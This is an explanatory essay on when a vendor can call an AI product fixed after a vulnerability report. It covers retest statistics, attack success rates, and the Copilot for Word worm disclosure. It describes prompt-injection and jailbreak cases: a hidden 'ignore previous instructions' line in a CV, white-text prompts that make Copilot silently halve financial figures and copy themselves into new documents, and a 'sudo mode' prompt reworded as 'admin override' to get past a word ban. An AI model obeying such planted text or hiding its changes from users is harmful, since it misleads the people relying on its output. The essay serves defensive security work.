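# Declaring an AI system fixed after a vulnerability report

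## What "fixed" means in ordinary software, and what changes with an AI model

In vulnerability disclosure, someone (the reporter) tells a product's maker (the vendor) about a security flaw so that the vendor can repair it before anyone exploits it. A vulnerability is any behaviour of the product that breaks its security policy, whether or not anyone wrote that policy down. The exchange normally ends when the vendor declares the flaw fixed. "Fixed" has a fairly settled meaning in ordinary software, but not in products built on large language models. These models are the programs behind chat assistants, and they learn from very large amounts of text to predict how a piece of writing continues. The vendor of a product built on one can make a real change in response to a report and still find that the same trick works one time in fifty.

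### One ordinary flaw, from report to closure

Many applications query their databases in SQL. SQL injection, a flaw known for nearly thirty years, occurs when a program inserts a user's text directly into a query. Suppose a public library lets members look up their loans by surname. Typing `Marsh` produces `SELECT title FROM loans WHERE member = 'Marsh'`. If someone types `x' OR 'a'='a` instead, the first quotation mark ends the surname early, and the query now ends with `WHERE member = 'x' OR 'a'='a'`. Since 'a' always equals 'a', the condition is true for every row, and the page lists everyone's loans.

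A reporter sends this in. The library's developers type the same string and see the same list, which confirms the finding (a finding is one reported, reproducible way of making a system do something it should not). They then trace the cause to the line that does the pasting. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates vulnerability reports, warns that a report often describes only one path to a flaw when other paths lead to the same code, and that developers copy faulty code between projects. So the library's developers check their other search forms.

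The repair is a parameterised query. The program sends the database a template, `WHERE member = ?`, and sends the surname separately. The database determines what the query does before it uses the surname, so nothing a visitor types can become part of the command. The query now treats the string from the report as a surname and finds no matching member.

The developers next run the exploit again to check whether it still works after the claimed fix. They also run their regression tests, a standing set of checks that catches features the change has broken. They add the reported string to that set so that a test fails if a later edit brings the fault back (a regression). Then they publish an advisory. *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), which the US cybersecurity agency CISA wrote with the NSA and agencies from Japan, the Netherlands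 and Britain, advises vendors to share the fix with the reporter for validation, look for other flaws of the same class, issue a public advisory and create an entry in CVE, the shared catalogue of known vulnerabilities. The international standard for this work, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Security techniques — Vulnerability handling processes* (2019), calls the phases preparation, receipt, verification, remediation development, release and post-release.

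The developers could have simply banned the apostrophe. The retest would have come back clean, but Mrs O'Brien could no longer have looked up her loans. Even in ordinary software, stopping an exploit doesn't always mean the flaw has been repaired properly. In *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, Le, Shi and Xing (2026) had AI models write patches for 112 historical bugs in 84 open-source projects. They checked whether each patched program still built, no longer crashed when exploited, and passed both the existing regression tests and the tests the original developers had written alongside their own fix. With Claude Opus 4.7, the newest model they tried, 90.2% of the patches stopped the exploit and 60.7% passed the developers' tests, so about a third of the patches that stopped the exploit failed the stricter check.

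Some of the patches in that third do close the hole. In one PHP bug that the paper works through, a defensive patch stops the crash but also rejects input that the language is supposed to accept, which is the same mistake as the apostrophe ban. The patches were machine-written, so the figure is weak evidence of how often human developers do the same.

### Remediation and mitigation

The standards use "remediation" more loosely than the library example suggests. ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2020), the disclosure standard numbered 29147, defines it as a "change made to a product or service to remove or mitigate a vulnerability". The companion standard on handling, 30111, uses the same definition. In an older edition of 30111, reproduced in INCITS's *Information technology* (2014), the term already covered changes meant either to resolve a flaw or to mitigate it. 29147 doesn't define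 mitigation, though a note in it says that mitigations are also called workarounds or countermeasures. FIRST, an association of incident response teams, defines mitigation as actions that reduce the likelihood that someone exploits a vulnerability or the impact if they do.

Under the ISO wording, a vendor that has only made an attack rarer can announce a remediation and be technically correct. This does little damage where a full fix usually follows, which is why CERT/CC treats mitigation as a stopgap, but it causes real confusion where no full fix exists. It is clearer to separate the two terms. Remediation removes the vulnerability, as the parameterised query does. Mitigation lowers the likelihood or the harm of an attack without removing its cause, as taking the loans page offline until Monday does. Residual risk is the risk that remains once the mitigations are in place, and risk acceptance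 is a recorded decision by a named owner to operate with it.

### The same mistake in a language model

In prompt injection, a model reads material that contains instructions and follows them as if its user had given them. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a language model to score job applications. The software gives the model an instruction, roughly "score whether this CV meets our requirements", and then appends each candidate's CV. One candidate has hidden a line in the file telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the application for interview, and the model approves it.

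The hidden line is the payload, the exact text, image or file that carries the attack. The flaw class is the underlying weakness, which here is that the model obeys instructions hidden in a document. A variant is a changed payload that exploits the same flaw class, such as the same request written in French or worded as a note from the hiring manager.

As in SQL injection, the program pastes a stranger's text next to a command, and the text takes effect as a command. But a database handles commands and data differently, so a parameterised query can keep them separate. A language model has no such boundary. It receives one sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) that includes both the recruiter's instruction and the candidate's hidden line, and computes which token is likely to come next. The developer has no equivalent of the `?` placeholder for the CV, which is why David C doubts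 that anyone will ever close this flaw as developers closed SQL injection.

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its developer has trained or set it to refuse. It typically comes from the person typing, whereas the hidden line in the CV came from a third party. NVISO's *Why the pentesting playbook doesn’t fit*, a 2026 post from a security firm, describes a harmless one. A team shipped a chatbot with one rule, never to reveal its system prompt, which is the standing text that a developer places ahead of every conversation. They had tested it against known jailbreaks. Two days after launch a user got the instructions out with a variation on role confusion that the test suite lacked. (Usage is not uniform here. NVISO also counts malicious messages from the user as "direct" prompt injection.)

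Attack success rate is the share of attempts in a stated test that achieve the attacker's goal. If a tester submits the doctored CV 200 times and the model approves it 30 times, the rate is 15%. The test has to be stated because the rate depends on the test as well as the product. Rewording the payload may change the rate, and an adaptive attack, one designed against the particular defence in place, may change it a lot.

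### What the old routine takes for granted

The library's developers assumed, probably without ever discussing it, that the same input gives the same result, that the cause is somewhere in the code, and that the patched version stays as they patched it.

Language models break the assumption of repeatable results because they usually sample their output. At each step the model computes a probability for every possible next token and the software draws one at random, so the same CV can pass one test and fail the next. An attack that works one time in ten has a 90% chance of failing in a single retest even if nothing has been fixed, so one clean retest is weak evidence of a fix. Engineers can keep the random seed constant and set the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero. NVISO notes that this makes test runs easier to reproduce but that an attacker can still manipulate the model.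 Ordinary software is not perfectly repeatable either. Some bugs depend on the timing of two processes, and Le and colleagues ran every exploit ten times for that reason. But a timing bug still comes from a definite fault in the code, and the crashes stop once a developer removes it.

That depends on there being a fault to find. A language model's behaviour comes from its weights, which are numbers (billions of them in large models) that training adjusts little by little. No programmer wrote a line telling the model to obey instructions in CVs, so there is no line to delete. *Securing AI* (Lohn and Hoffman, 2022), a policy brief from a Georgetown University research centre, argues that machine learning models in general are shaped by data, so there is rarely a simple, localised error to correct. Its main example is a competition to harden image classifiers against subtle noise patterns that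 make them misread a picture. The winning entry trained on more than a billion images, its accuracy fell from 79% to 62%, and altered pictures still fooled it more than half the time. The brief also reports that OpenAI noticed a bug affecting GPT-3 but decided against retraining the model to correct it, which would have cost an estimated $4.6 million. These figures are old, and image classifiers are not chat assistants, but the reason behind the figures still applies because today's models also get their behaviour from training.

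People also expect a patch to ordinary software to last. The software carries a version number, and vendors commonly publish a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. A customer's security team can see which machines run the repaired version. Many AI products run on the vendor's servers, so the customer has no file to fingerprint and may not learn that the vendor has put a different model behind the same product name. Ordinary websites also change without notice. The library might update its site every night, but the parameterised query stays in the source code from one night to the next, along with the test that checks it. A newly trained model doesn't carry over a fix in this way, so the vendor must train in any resistance the previous model had learned and measure it again. Lohn and Hoffman add that vendors tailor some models to each user, so a fix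 confirmed on one copy may not hold on the next.

### Five changes that vendors call a fix

Suppose the recruiter reports the doctored CV and the vendor replies that it has fixed the problem. The vendor could mean any of five different changes.

The easiest fix is to edit the system prompt. The vendor adds a sentence telling the model to treat everything in a CV as data, and perhaps wraps the CV in tags that mark where it begins and ends. David C cites work at Microsoft which found that this kind of marking makes injection harder. But nothing forces the model to obey the added sentence. It is in the same sequence of text as the attacker's payload, and a cleverly worded payload can override it. Someone tidying up the system prompt later can also delete the sentence without knowing what it was for.

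A vendor can instead leave the model unchanged and add a classifier, a separate filter that reads the model's input or output and blocks whatever resembles an attack. A crude filter is a list of forbidden phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". David C is wary of these lists because attackers have endless ways to rephrase. A classifier that has learned from examples can catch more than exact wordings, but it misses some attacks and blocks some harmless text, such as the honest CV of someone who works on prompt injection. NVISO notes that verification models often introduce new attack surfaces.

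Further training changes the model's weights, which produce the behaviour. The vendor trains the model on many doctored CVs paired with the correct response, until it gives the recruiter's instruction priority over anything in the document. The model may then resist payloads that nobody has reported yet, or it may have learned little beyond the examples, and nobody can tell which by reading the weights. Training can also do damage elsewhere. Lohn and Hoffman reported early indications that hardening a system against one kind of attack can weaken it against another. They gave the example of a defence that makes it harder to hide a tank from an image classifier but easier to make the classifier detect tanks where there are none.

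In a model swap, the vendor replaces the model, usually with a newer one. The doctored CV may then stop working only because the new model responds differently to that wording, even though nobody has worked on the flaw, and variants may still succeed. Older attacks that the vendor had trained the previous model to resist may also start working again. This is a regression in the ordinary sense, except that nobody can point to the edit that caused it.

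The last kind of change is a structural control, a restriction that ordinary code outside the model enforces, whatever the model outputs. David C passes on a rule from a discussion between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Under this rule, the model that reads CVs for the recruiter can write a score into a field and do nothing else. No code path lets it send an invitation or open another candidate's file, so hidden text can't make it do either. Because the control is ordinary code, the old routine of locating, patching and retesting applies again. The control can still fail through ordinary bugs or a route that the designers overlooked, and it removes useful features, such as having the model send invitations for the recruiter. A hidden line in a CV can also still raise the score,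 because scoring is the job that the recruiter gave the model.

People who handle these reports disagree about which of the five changes justifies the word "fixed". Some call a report fixed when the attack it describes stops working. Others call it fixed when a measured attack success rate falls below an agreed limit. A stricter group accepts only a design that makes the harm impossible, whatever the model outputs. A fourth group holds that such a flaw is never fixed, and that the vendor can only manage it as an accepted residual risk for as long as the product runs.

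## The view that a report is fixed when the reported attack stops working

The least demanding of the four positions is that a report is fixed once the vendor's staff repeat the reporter's steps and the attack no longer works. People who run reporting queues probably act on this position more often than they argue for it, but there is a good case for it.

The reporter and the vendor can settle little more than whether a single finding has been fixed. Both can submit the doctored CV from the recruiter example and look at the score. But they can't test whether the model will resist every hidden instruction, because the possible wordings are endless. A vendor that promised such resistance could not show that it had kept the promise.

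The vendor also tracks reports in a database, with one entry for each. Suppose 300 prompt injection reports arrive in a year and the vendor keeps each one open until its model no longer obeys hidden instructions. If nobody ever closes that flaw, which David C thinks is possible, all 300 stay open for good. A report whose payload the vendor blocked in April then looks the same as one nobody has read, and staff can't use the tracker to find the reports that need work.

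Reporters also need to know when a report is closed. Many expect a bounty (a payment for a valid report), and they usually hold back publication until the vendor has a fix or a deadline passes. Closing the single finding made obvious sense in a case described by Head Topics' *RubrikがMicrosoft 365 Copilotの脆弱性と攻撃手法ChatMateを公開*, an item on a Japanese news aggregator. The security company Rubrik found that a document with hidden instructions could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant break out of the sandbox, the sealed-off environment where it runs code. The attacker could then send instructions to the victim's Copilot and read the replies. The break-out depended on a path traversal bug, which lets a program reach files outside its permitted folder. Rubrik reported it in February 2026, Microsoft repaired it on its own servers in April, and Microsoft paid $48,000. Copilot may well still follow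 hidden instructions in documents, but it is hard to see what anyone would gain from keeping Rubrik's report open until that stops.

Blocking the reported payload also protects users. Anyone who gets hold of a working payload can copy it, and most people who copy an attack don't know how to rework it. A vendor can often block a known payload within days, while a new model or a redesigned product takes far longer. The vendor shouldn't leave a working attack alone while it looks for a better fix.

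One failed attempt to repeat an attack is weak evidence that it has stopped working. If the attack still worked one time in ten, the staff would need to see 29 failures in a row before the probability of getting that result by luck fell below 5% (0.9^29 ≈ 0.047). "The reported attack stops working" should therefore mean that it failed every time in a stated number of attempts.

### The labels for a closed report

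HackerOne and Bugcrowd, two companies that run bounty programmes for vendors, both use the status "Resolved" for a valid report that the vendor has fixed. The status doesn't include a number, so a vendor that has cut an attack's success rate from 40% to 2% would naturally record that in the report's comment thread, which outsiders can't read unless the parties publish it.

In a CVE record, the vendor can mark each version of a product as "affected", "unaffected" or "unknown", but not as "affected, but less often". The vendor could give the attack's remaining success rate in the free-text fields for the flaw, the solution and any workaround, but the format has no dedicated field for it.

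For years, the closest thing to an official label for a fix was a metric in CVSS, the system that scores a vulnerability's severity from 0 to 10. Version 3.1 calls this optional metric Remediation Level. CERT/CC's *Remediation Level*, a reference page on the metric, defines "Official Fix" as a complete vendor solution, either a final patch that "eliminates the vulnerability" or an upgrade that doesn't have it. "Temporary Fix" covers an official stopgap such as a hotfix, and "Workaround" covers an unofficial remedy that doesn't come from the vendor.

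A published score records the whole judgement as a single letter. The documentation of MedCrypt, a medical-device security firm, explains a version 3.1 score in which "RL:O" stands for an official fix. An official fix lowers the score only slightly. FIRST's formula for version 3.1 multiplies the score by 0.95, so a flaw rated 7.4 drops to 7.1 after rounding up.

A vendor that has blocked one payload would struggle to justify calling the result an "Official Fix" under CERT/CC's definition, unless it counts the payload itself as the vulnerability. "Temporary Fix" is closer, but it implies that a permanent fix is coming.

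The current version of CVSS, 4.0, avoids the problem by dropping the Remediation Level metric. *Understanding CVSS v4 and everything you need to know* (2023), from the security company Qualys, and *CVSS V4.0*, from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, both list it among the removed metrics. A 4.0 score therefore doesn't record whether a fix exists or how well it works.

Version 4.0 did add some optional metrics, which Rapid7 (2023) listed shortly before the final release, covering such things as whether an attacker can automate the exploit and how urgent the supplier considers the problem. One of them, Vulnerability Response Effort, rates how much work the remedy takes, but not how often the attack still succeeds. Attack Complexity is a little more relevant because, as Qualys explains, it now reflects how much engineering an attacker needs to get around defences. Someone who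 has to reword a blocked prompt does need slightly more effort than before. But the metric has only two values, low and high, so it can't show how often the attack succeeds.

Vendors choose their own words to describe partial fixes. In 2025 the security firm Aim Security reported EchoLeak, a flaw that could expose a company's data through Microsoft's Copilot. Fortune (2025) wrote that Microsoft said it had already fixed the issue, then quoted a spokesperson's statement that the company had "updated our products to mitigate this issue". "Fixed" and "mitigate" refer to the same change, and a reader can't tell from either word whether a reworded attack would have worked.

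Third-party summaries are no more precise. OffSeq, a site that tracks vulnerabilities, gives the severity of CVE-2026-21521, a flaw in Word's Copilot, as a number and a row of codes, but it describes the state of the fix in a sentence stating that no patches are currently available.

### Copilot for Word, March to July 2026

In 2026 Microsoft blocked a reported attack on Copilot for Word, but the weakness behind it remained. Copilot for Word drafts and edits documents, using the customer's other files as sources. In *Context Collapse, Part 3*, Håkon Måløy (2026) showed that an attacker can hide a prompt injection in one of those files.

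The attack works because Word removes colour and font size before it sends a document's text to the model. The model therefore receives white text on a white page, which a person doesn't notice, as ordinary text. In Måløy's demonstration, Copilot halved every financial figure in a quarterly report and copied the hidden instructions into the new report, without mentioning either change to the user.

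Måløy then removed the original malicious file. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Copilot for Word Can Copy Hidden Prompts Into New Documents* (2026) describes how he attached only the infected first-quarter report to a second-quarter draft, and Copilot halved the draft's figures and copied the hidden instructions into it. He therefore calls the attack a worm, meaning malicious code that copies itself from place to place. It spreads only when somebody drafts or edits with Copilot while an infected file is among the sources, but the user doesn't have to pick that file. In one test, Copilot searched the user's OneDrive storage and found the malicious document by itself. Måløy's disclosure doesn't report any real attacks of this kind.

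Måløy sent his report to the Microsoft Security Response Center (MSRC), the team that handles vulnerability reports, on 6 March. He included the steps, videos and exact prompts, and told Microsoft he would wait 90 days before publishing. MSRC opened a case on 9 March. On 31 March Microsoft confirmed the behaviour, and its product teams began work on it.

The first mitigation went live on 3 April as part of a new feature called Edit with Copilot. On 9 April Måløy verified that his original wording no longer worked there, though his timeline doesn't give the number of attempts. If a report is fixed when the reported attack stops working, this one was fixed within five weeks.

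On the same day, Måløy reproduced the behaviour in Edit with Copilot using a new prompt with a different task. He reported this separately, and MSRC opened a second case on 10 April.

The second case took much longer. On 8 June Microsoft asked Måløy to delay publication, and they moved the date to 15 July. On 14 July Microsoft deployed its second mitigation, an upgrade of the underlying model to OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The next day Måløy reproduced the whole attack, including the self-copying, on GPT-5.6, by then the latest model available. That day's result shows that the attack still worked on the product's next model, but not whether it would have worked on GPT-5.5, the model Microsoft had just introduced. Several news reports nonetheless described it as breaking the fix.

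He then offered Microsoft two more weeks, according to TechRadar's *Expert warns this dangerous Microsoft Word worm can burrow into Copilot*. On 28 July the attack still worked with every mitigation in place, and he published his account 144 days after the first report. He described the mechanism but withheld the full payload. He reasoned that organisations can't reduce a risk they haven't heard of, and that they would be just as exposed if he stayed silent.

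### What Microsoft closed and what stayed open

Microsoft's statement to The Register, a technology news site, begins "We have addressed the findings reported by the researcher". TechRadar reprinted the statement but paraphrased it as saying that Microsoft had "reviewed" the findings, which is a much weaker claim. Måløy concluded that the "vulnerability class therefore remains exploitable at the time of publication". Microsoft's statement and Måløy's conclusion may seem to contradict each other.

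They are describing different things. Closing a finding means stopping the reported payload from achieving its goal, while closing a flaw class means stopping every payload that exploits the same weakness. The parameterised query in the library example did both with one edit, so developers who repair that kind of flaw rarely need separate words for them. In Copilot's case, Microsoft closed the finding but not the flaw class.

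In a passage quoted in jmason.ie's blog post *AI Worming through Word* (2026), Måløy concedes that Microsoft "successfully mitigated the originally submitted PoC prompt" (PoC means proof of concept). He adds that each fix blocked the specific payloads he had reported, and that he had to alter them to get the behaviour back. But he objects that an altered payload still exploits the same flaw and spreads in the same way.

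Microsoft's statement also treats the findings and the class of risk separately. It describes the findings in the past tense, then says in the present tense that the company uses several layers of safeguards "to address this class of risk" and is "continuously strengthening" them. Microsoft and Måløy disagree very little about the facts.

Microsoft's first sentence still isn't a good one. It is true if "the findings" means the prompts that Måløy submitted in March and April. But by his account, the original report also described the wider class, and the demonstration he published on 28 July worked with all the mitigations deployed. If "the findings" includes either of those, "addressed" can only mean that Microsoft has done some work on them. Most people who read the sentence in a news story would think the attack no longer works, and a customer could reasonably go back to drafting reports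 from outside documents because of it.

Some of the coverage made the opposite mistake. Joos (2026), in *A security researcher built a self-spreading worm that hides inside Word docs*, wrote that two fix attempts had failed. Neither attempt closed the whole class of attack, but the April change did stop the prompt from the first case from working in Edit with Copilot. The developer Willison (2026) was more exact when he wrote that no mitigation "covers the full class of attack".

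There doesn't seem to be an official record that might clear this up. The Hacker News searched the main vulnerability databases and Microsoft's update guide and found no CVE entry or separate advisory for the Word attack. Microsoft does sometimes issue CVE numbers for this kind of flaw. iTnews' *Microsoft can't kill dogged researcher's Copilot for Word worm* reports that one of Måløy's earlier findings, in which hidden instructions in emails manipulated Copilot in Outlook, became CVE-2026-55145. That fix works only if the customer has switched on a setting that flags external senders, which the label "Resolved" doesn't indicate either.

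The missing record matters more because there were two cases. When a patch for ordinary software turns out to be incomplete, the vendor may issue a new CVE number for what the patch missed. Help Net Security's *Microsoft fixes exploited Mark of the Web bypass vulnerability (CVE-2026-96951)* (2026) quotes a researcher at the security firm Tenable on a Windows example: CVE-2026-32202 covered what the patch for CVE-2026-21510 had missed. Anyone can look up both numbers and see that the first patch was incomplete. MSRC similarly opened a second case for the new prompt in April, but outsiders know about that case only because Måløy published his timeline.

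The case for closing findings individually still holds up reasonably well. MSRC had good reason to treat the March prompt as fixed once it stopped working, and to give the new prompt its own entry. But the word "fixed" causes problems when it is used with customers, because a company deciding whether Copilot may read outside documents mainly needs to know whether some other prompt would work. Måløy told customers that nothing they could do on their side would fully solve the problem. He advised them to treat outside documents as untrusted and to check Copilot's output before sharing it.

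A vendor could close a single finding and still be candid with those customers. For the first Copilot case, the note might have read: "The prompt submitted on 6 March no longer works in Edit with Copilot as of 9 April. A different prompt produces the same behaviour, and we have opened a second case for it." This note would fit in the free text of a CVE record or an advisory.

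## The view that a fix is a measured drop below an agreed limit

People who define a fix by measurement want the vendor and the reporter to agree on a maximum attack success rate, say 1%, before the vendor changes anything. Afterwards, a tester repeats the attack enough times to show that the true rate is below that limit, and the vendor publishes the test result next to the word "fixed". People who hold this view would first ask how many times Måløy tried his March prompt when he checked on 9 April that it no longer worked in Edit with Copilot, since he may have tried it three times or three hundred.

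This view suits products that sample their output. The vendor can promise that a particular CV will sway the model less than one time in a hundred, and somebody else can check that promise. Engineers can also rank two candidate fixes by how often the attack still succeeds, which they can't do if they only know that both passed. The limit has to be agreed before testing because a team with a release date can talk itself into accepting almost any number once it has seen the result.

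### How many clean retests it takes

Suppose the doctored CV fools the recruiter's model 5% of the time and the vendor ships a change that does nothing. Each retest has a 95% chance of passing. Twenty in a row pass with probability 0.95^20, or about 36%, so the vendor would declare a useless change a fix more than a third of the time.

Running the same arithmetic backwards gives the number of retests needed. If the true rate is p, the probability of n clean retests is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives 1 − 0.05^(1/n), the 95% upper bound on the rate. At any higher rate, n clean retests would occur less than one time in twenty. The bound is close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

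| Clean retests in a row | 95% upper bound on the success rate | Chance that an unfixed 5% attack passes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 60% |
| 20 | 13.9% | 36% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 21% |
| 59 | 5.0% | 4.8% |
| 299 | 1.0% | under 0.001% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | practically zero |

Thirty clean retests are compatible with an attack that works almost one time in ten, though they probably sound thorough to most people. Lowering the limit tenfold takes ten times as many runs. That is manageable for a model that scores a CV in two seconds, but if each run is a twenty-minute task, 2,995 runs take about 1,000 hours of machine time.

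A fix can still pass testing after a single successful attack. A tester can bound the attack's success rate at 1% with one success in 473 runs, or two in 628, provided the tester chose the number of runs beforehand.

The 95% describes the procedure, not the chance that any particular fix is good. If a company retests 200 fixes a year and every one sits exactly at the limit, about ten will pass by luck.

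This assumes that the runs are independent, so each one needs a fresh session and the product's normal random sampling. If a tester fixes the random seed and sets the temperature to zero, 299 runs are more or less the same test repeated.

### An attacker who keeps trying

A 1% limit is weaker than it sounds if the attacker can try again. If each try independently succeeds with probability p, the probability of at least one success in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)^k. At a 1% success rate, an attacker with 100 tries has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. To keep that chance at 5%, the vendor would need a rate of about 0.05% per try, and a tester would need roughly 5,800 runs without a successful attack to demonstrate it.

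The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, measured how repeating an attack affects its success against AI agents, which carry out tasks such as sending email on a user's behalf. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first released in January 2025, describes tests in which an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet encountered hidden instructions while working on an ordinary task. The instructions had five malicious goals, which ranged from sending a harmless email to a stranger, through running a malicious script, to stealing the user's five largest files and demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57% when CAISI tried each attack once and 80% when it tried each attack 25 times.

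The average was lower than the formula predicts because the five goals were not equally easy. An attack that works 57% of the time is virtually certain to succeed at least once in 25 tries, so equally easy goals would have given an average close to 100%. CAISI found a high success rate for the malicious script and a low one for the theft of files.

Later figures follow the same pattern. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals but still falls* reports that, in a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, strong attacks beat the model 4.7% of the time on one try, 33.6% within ten and 63% within a hundred. Independent tries at 4.7% would have succeeded 38% of the time within ten and 99% within a hundred. VentureBeat reports that when the model's successor, Opus 4.6, operated a computer through its screen, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time on one try and 78.6%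 by the 200th, compared with almost 100% if the tries had been independent. With safeguards on, the rate by the 200th try was 57.1%.

The formula fails on these averages because each one mixes situations where the attack often works with others where it rarely does. The formula is right for one payload against one product. For a mixed benchmark, the measured figure for many tries is more useful than one calculated from the single-try average. Neither figure accounts for an attacker who learns from each failure and changes the payload.

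### The limits that people use

Published guidance on retesting mostly describes a procedure without giving numerical limits. ApXML, a site that teaches machine learning, tells testers to replay the original attack, try variations and look for side effects, and then to label the outcome "Success", "Partial Fix", "Ineffective Fix" or "Regression". The cycle of fixing and retesting ends at "an acceptable level of risk", but the guide doesn't specify an attack success rate or a number of attempts. NVISO argues that testers should check whether behaviour stays within bounds, since a language model has no single correct output, but it doesn't quantify those bounds.

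AI developers publish many figures in system cards, the documents they release with a model to describe its tests, but they seldom state a limit. Anthropic's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 gives success rates for prompt injection in coding, screen control and web browsing, with and without safeguards. It puts an attacker's chance of success on a Gray Swan benchmark at 0.2% on one try and 2.0% within fifteen. The section on prompt injection compares these rates with those of earlier models but doesn't name a rate at which Anthropic would call the problem fixed.

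OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 covers less than Anthropic's. According to VentureBeat, it reports a robustness score, where higher is better, for known attacks on connectors (links between the model and outside services). Customers can't directly compare that score with Anthropic's rates.

Gray Swan now runs a public tracker that applies the same test to every model. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives results ranging from 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, both within fifteen attacks.

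cph-sec's *Remediation Strategies* suggests that a fix for a critical vulnerability should block more than 95% of attacks and wrongly refuse fewer than 1% of legitimate requests. It is a chapter of an online handbook for red teams (testers who attack a system with its owner's permission).

Pairing the two numbers is sensible, but 95% is a poor standard for anything critical. An attack that gets through 5% of the time has a 54% chance of succeeding at least once in fifteen tries. The best model on the Gray Swan tracker was at 2.3% for the same number of attacks, though the tests differ, so the comparison is rough. The rule also doesn't set a sample size. A tester who sees 19 blocks in 20 runs has measured 95% but can't rule out a true attack success rate of 20%.

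The 95% figure is also ambiguous. Suppose a tester has 100 payloads. If each works one time in twenty, the fix blocks 95% of attacks. If 95 never work and five work every time, the fix also blocks 95%, but an attacker who finds one of the five can use it successfully every time. A team might reasonably use 95% as a progress target while developing a filter, but the limit for closing a report should depend on how many tries an attacker gets and how much harm one success does.

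### Reruns of one payload and samples of variants

The same handbook chapter describes a failed fix that rerunning the original prompt would not have exposed. A red team got a bank's chatbot to reveal dummy customer data with a "sudo mode" prompt, named after the command that gives administrator rights on many computers. The engineers tried banning the word "sudo", but the red team got through with "admin override". A tester could have replayed the original prompt a thousand times against the ban, seen no successes and correctly reported a bound of 0.3% on its success rate, but that bound would not have applied to any other prompt.

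If 300 clean runs consist of ten payloads run thirty times each, the tester has sampled only ten payloads, and up to 26% of similar payloads might still work (first row of the table). To bound that share at 5%, the tester needs 59 different payloads that all fail.

The attacks used in the test also have to differ from one another. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times*, warns that a large set of attacks may be one attack repeated, and reports that training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack. Automatic deduplication helps only a little if it looks for exact copies. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, analysed a public competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models. They removed duplicates by comparing cryptographic hashes, but a payload with one comma changed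 has a new hash and is kept. They also found families of attack that worked across 21 of the competition's 41 scenarios, so thousands of distinct texts may contain far fewer distinct ideas.

Their data also show how much a success rate depends on what the tester divides by. Contestants made 271,588 attempts and, after looking at the responses, submitted 67,634 of them for judging. Of these, 8,648 succeeded, which is 3.2% of attempts or 12.8% of submissions. The paper divides by attempts, which gives Claude Opus 4.5 the lowest rate at 0.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest at 8.5%.

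An average over scenarios can also hide a failure. In the Opus 5 card, attacks on the model while it controlled a screen succeeded in 0.54% of attempts, with extended reasoning on and no added safeguards. Anthropic made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios, so about 15 attempts succeeded. All of them were in one scenario, where the success rate was about 7.5%. A vendor with a 1% limit would pass if it averaged over the whole set, but the person who reported that one scenario would have good reason to object.

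Even a varied set of payloads represents only the kinds of attack its writers thought of. Nobody has a list of all possible wordings to sample from at random. For example, when CAISI and its British counterpart wrote new attacks for the specific model they were testing, the success rate rose from 11% to 81%. The statistical bound therefore covers only a stated collection of payloads, and testers need to search separately for attacks outside it.

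### Testing the unpatched system alongside

A retest needs a comparison with the old version because an attack can stop working for reasons unrelated to the fix. The test account may lack a permission, or a document converter may have dropped the hidden line before the model saw it. The doctored CV used to work 15% of the time on the unpatched system, so if it also fails there 50 times out of 50, something is wrong with the test. At the old success rate, the probability of 50 straight failures is about 0.03%.

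Running both versions in the same test also matters because rates from different tests don't compare well. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, includes new measurements of Opus 5. On the Gray Swan benchmark, the chance of a successful attack within fifteen tries was 4.8%, up from 2.0% in July. In coding, the share of successful attempts rose from 0.56% to 2.68%, and the number of scenarios with at least one success rose from 13 to 27 out of 40.

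The test had changed between the two cards. Gray Swan had added nine scenarios and several hundred attacks to the benchmark. In all the September tests, a safety filter could also redirect a request to the older Opus 4.8, as happens in Anthropic's products. That may explain part of the increase in coding, since Opus 4.8 had done much worse than Opus 5 on the coding tests in July. A vendor that had agreed to a 1% limit for coding attempts would have met it in July and missed it in September. Only a test of both versions under the same conditions can separate the effect of the fix from changes in the test.

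### Grader errors near zero

When a test involves thousands of runs, a program usually decides whether each attempt succeeded, and that program is often another language model. If an attack works 15% of the time, a judge that is wrong in one case out of 200 barely affects the measurement. When the success rate is near zero, the same error rate can determine whether the fix passes. If the judge mistakes one harmless output in 200 for a success, 2,995 runs of a perfect fix will produce about 15 false successes, so even a perfect fix will almost certainly fail to meet a limit of 0.1%. If the judge misses half of the real successes, 299 clean runs bound the rate at 2% instead of 1%.

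Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, report that many judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, even when its content is harmless. They add that a strong attack may also fool the judge, which then records the attack as a failure. In the worst case they discuss, the defence is built on the same model as the judge. It blocks every output the judge would flag as unsafe, so it scores perfectly, and the results omit any attacks that both miss.

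Ordinary code is a better judge when the harm is an action, because it can check whether the agent sent the email or deleted the file. Dziemian and colleagues used such a check in most scenarios, together with a model that scored the agent's final message from 0 to 10, mainly on whether it hid the attack from the user. They based the threshold of 7 on experience with earlier competitions and did not tune it on their own data. In the 32 scenarios that used both judges, an attack counted as failed if the agent did the damage and then admitted it. That rule suited a competition about concealed attacks, but a customer whose files were deleted would count the attack as successful.

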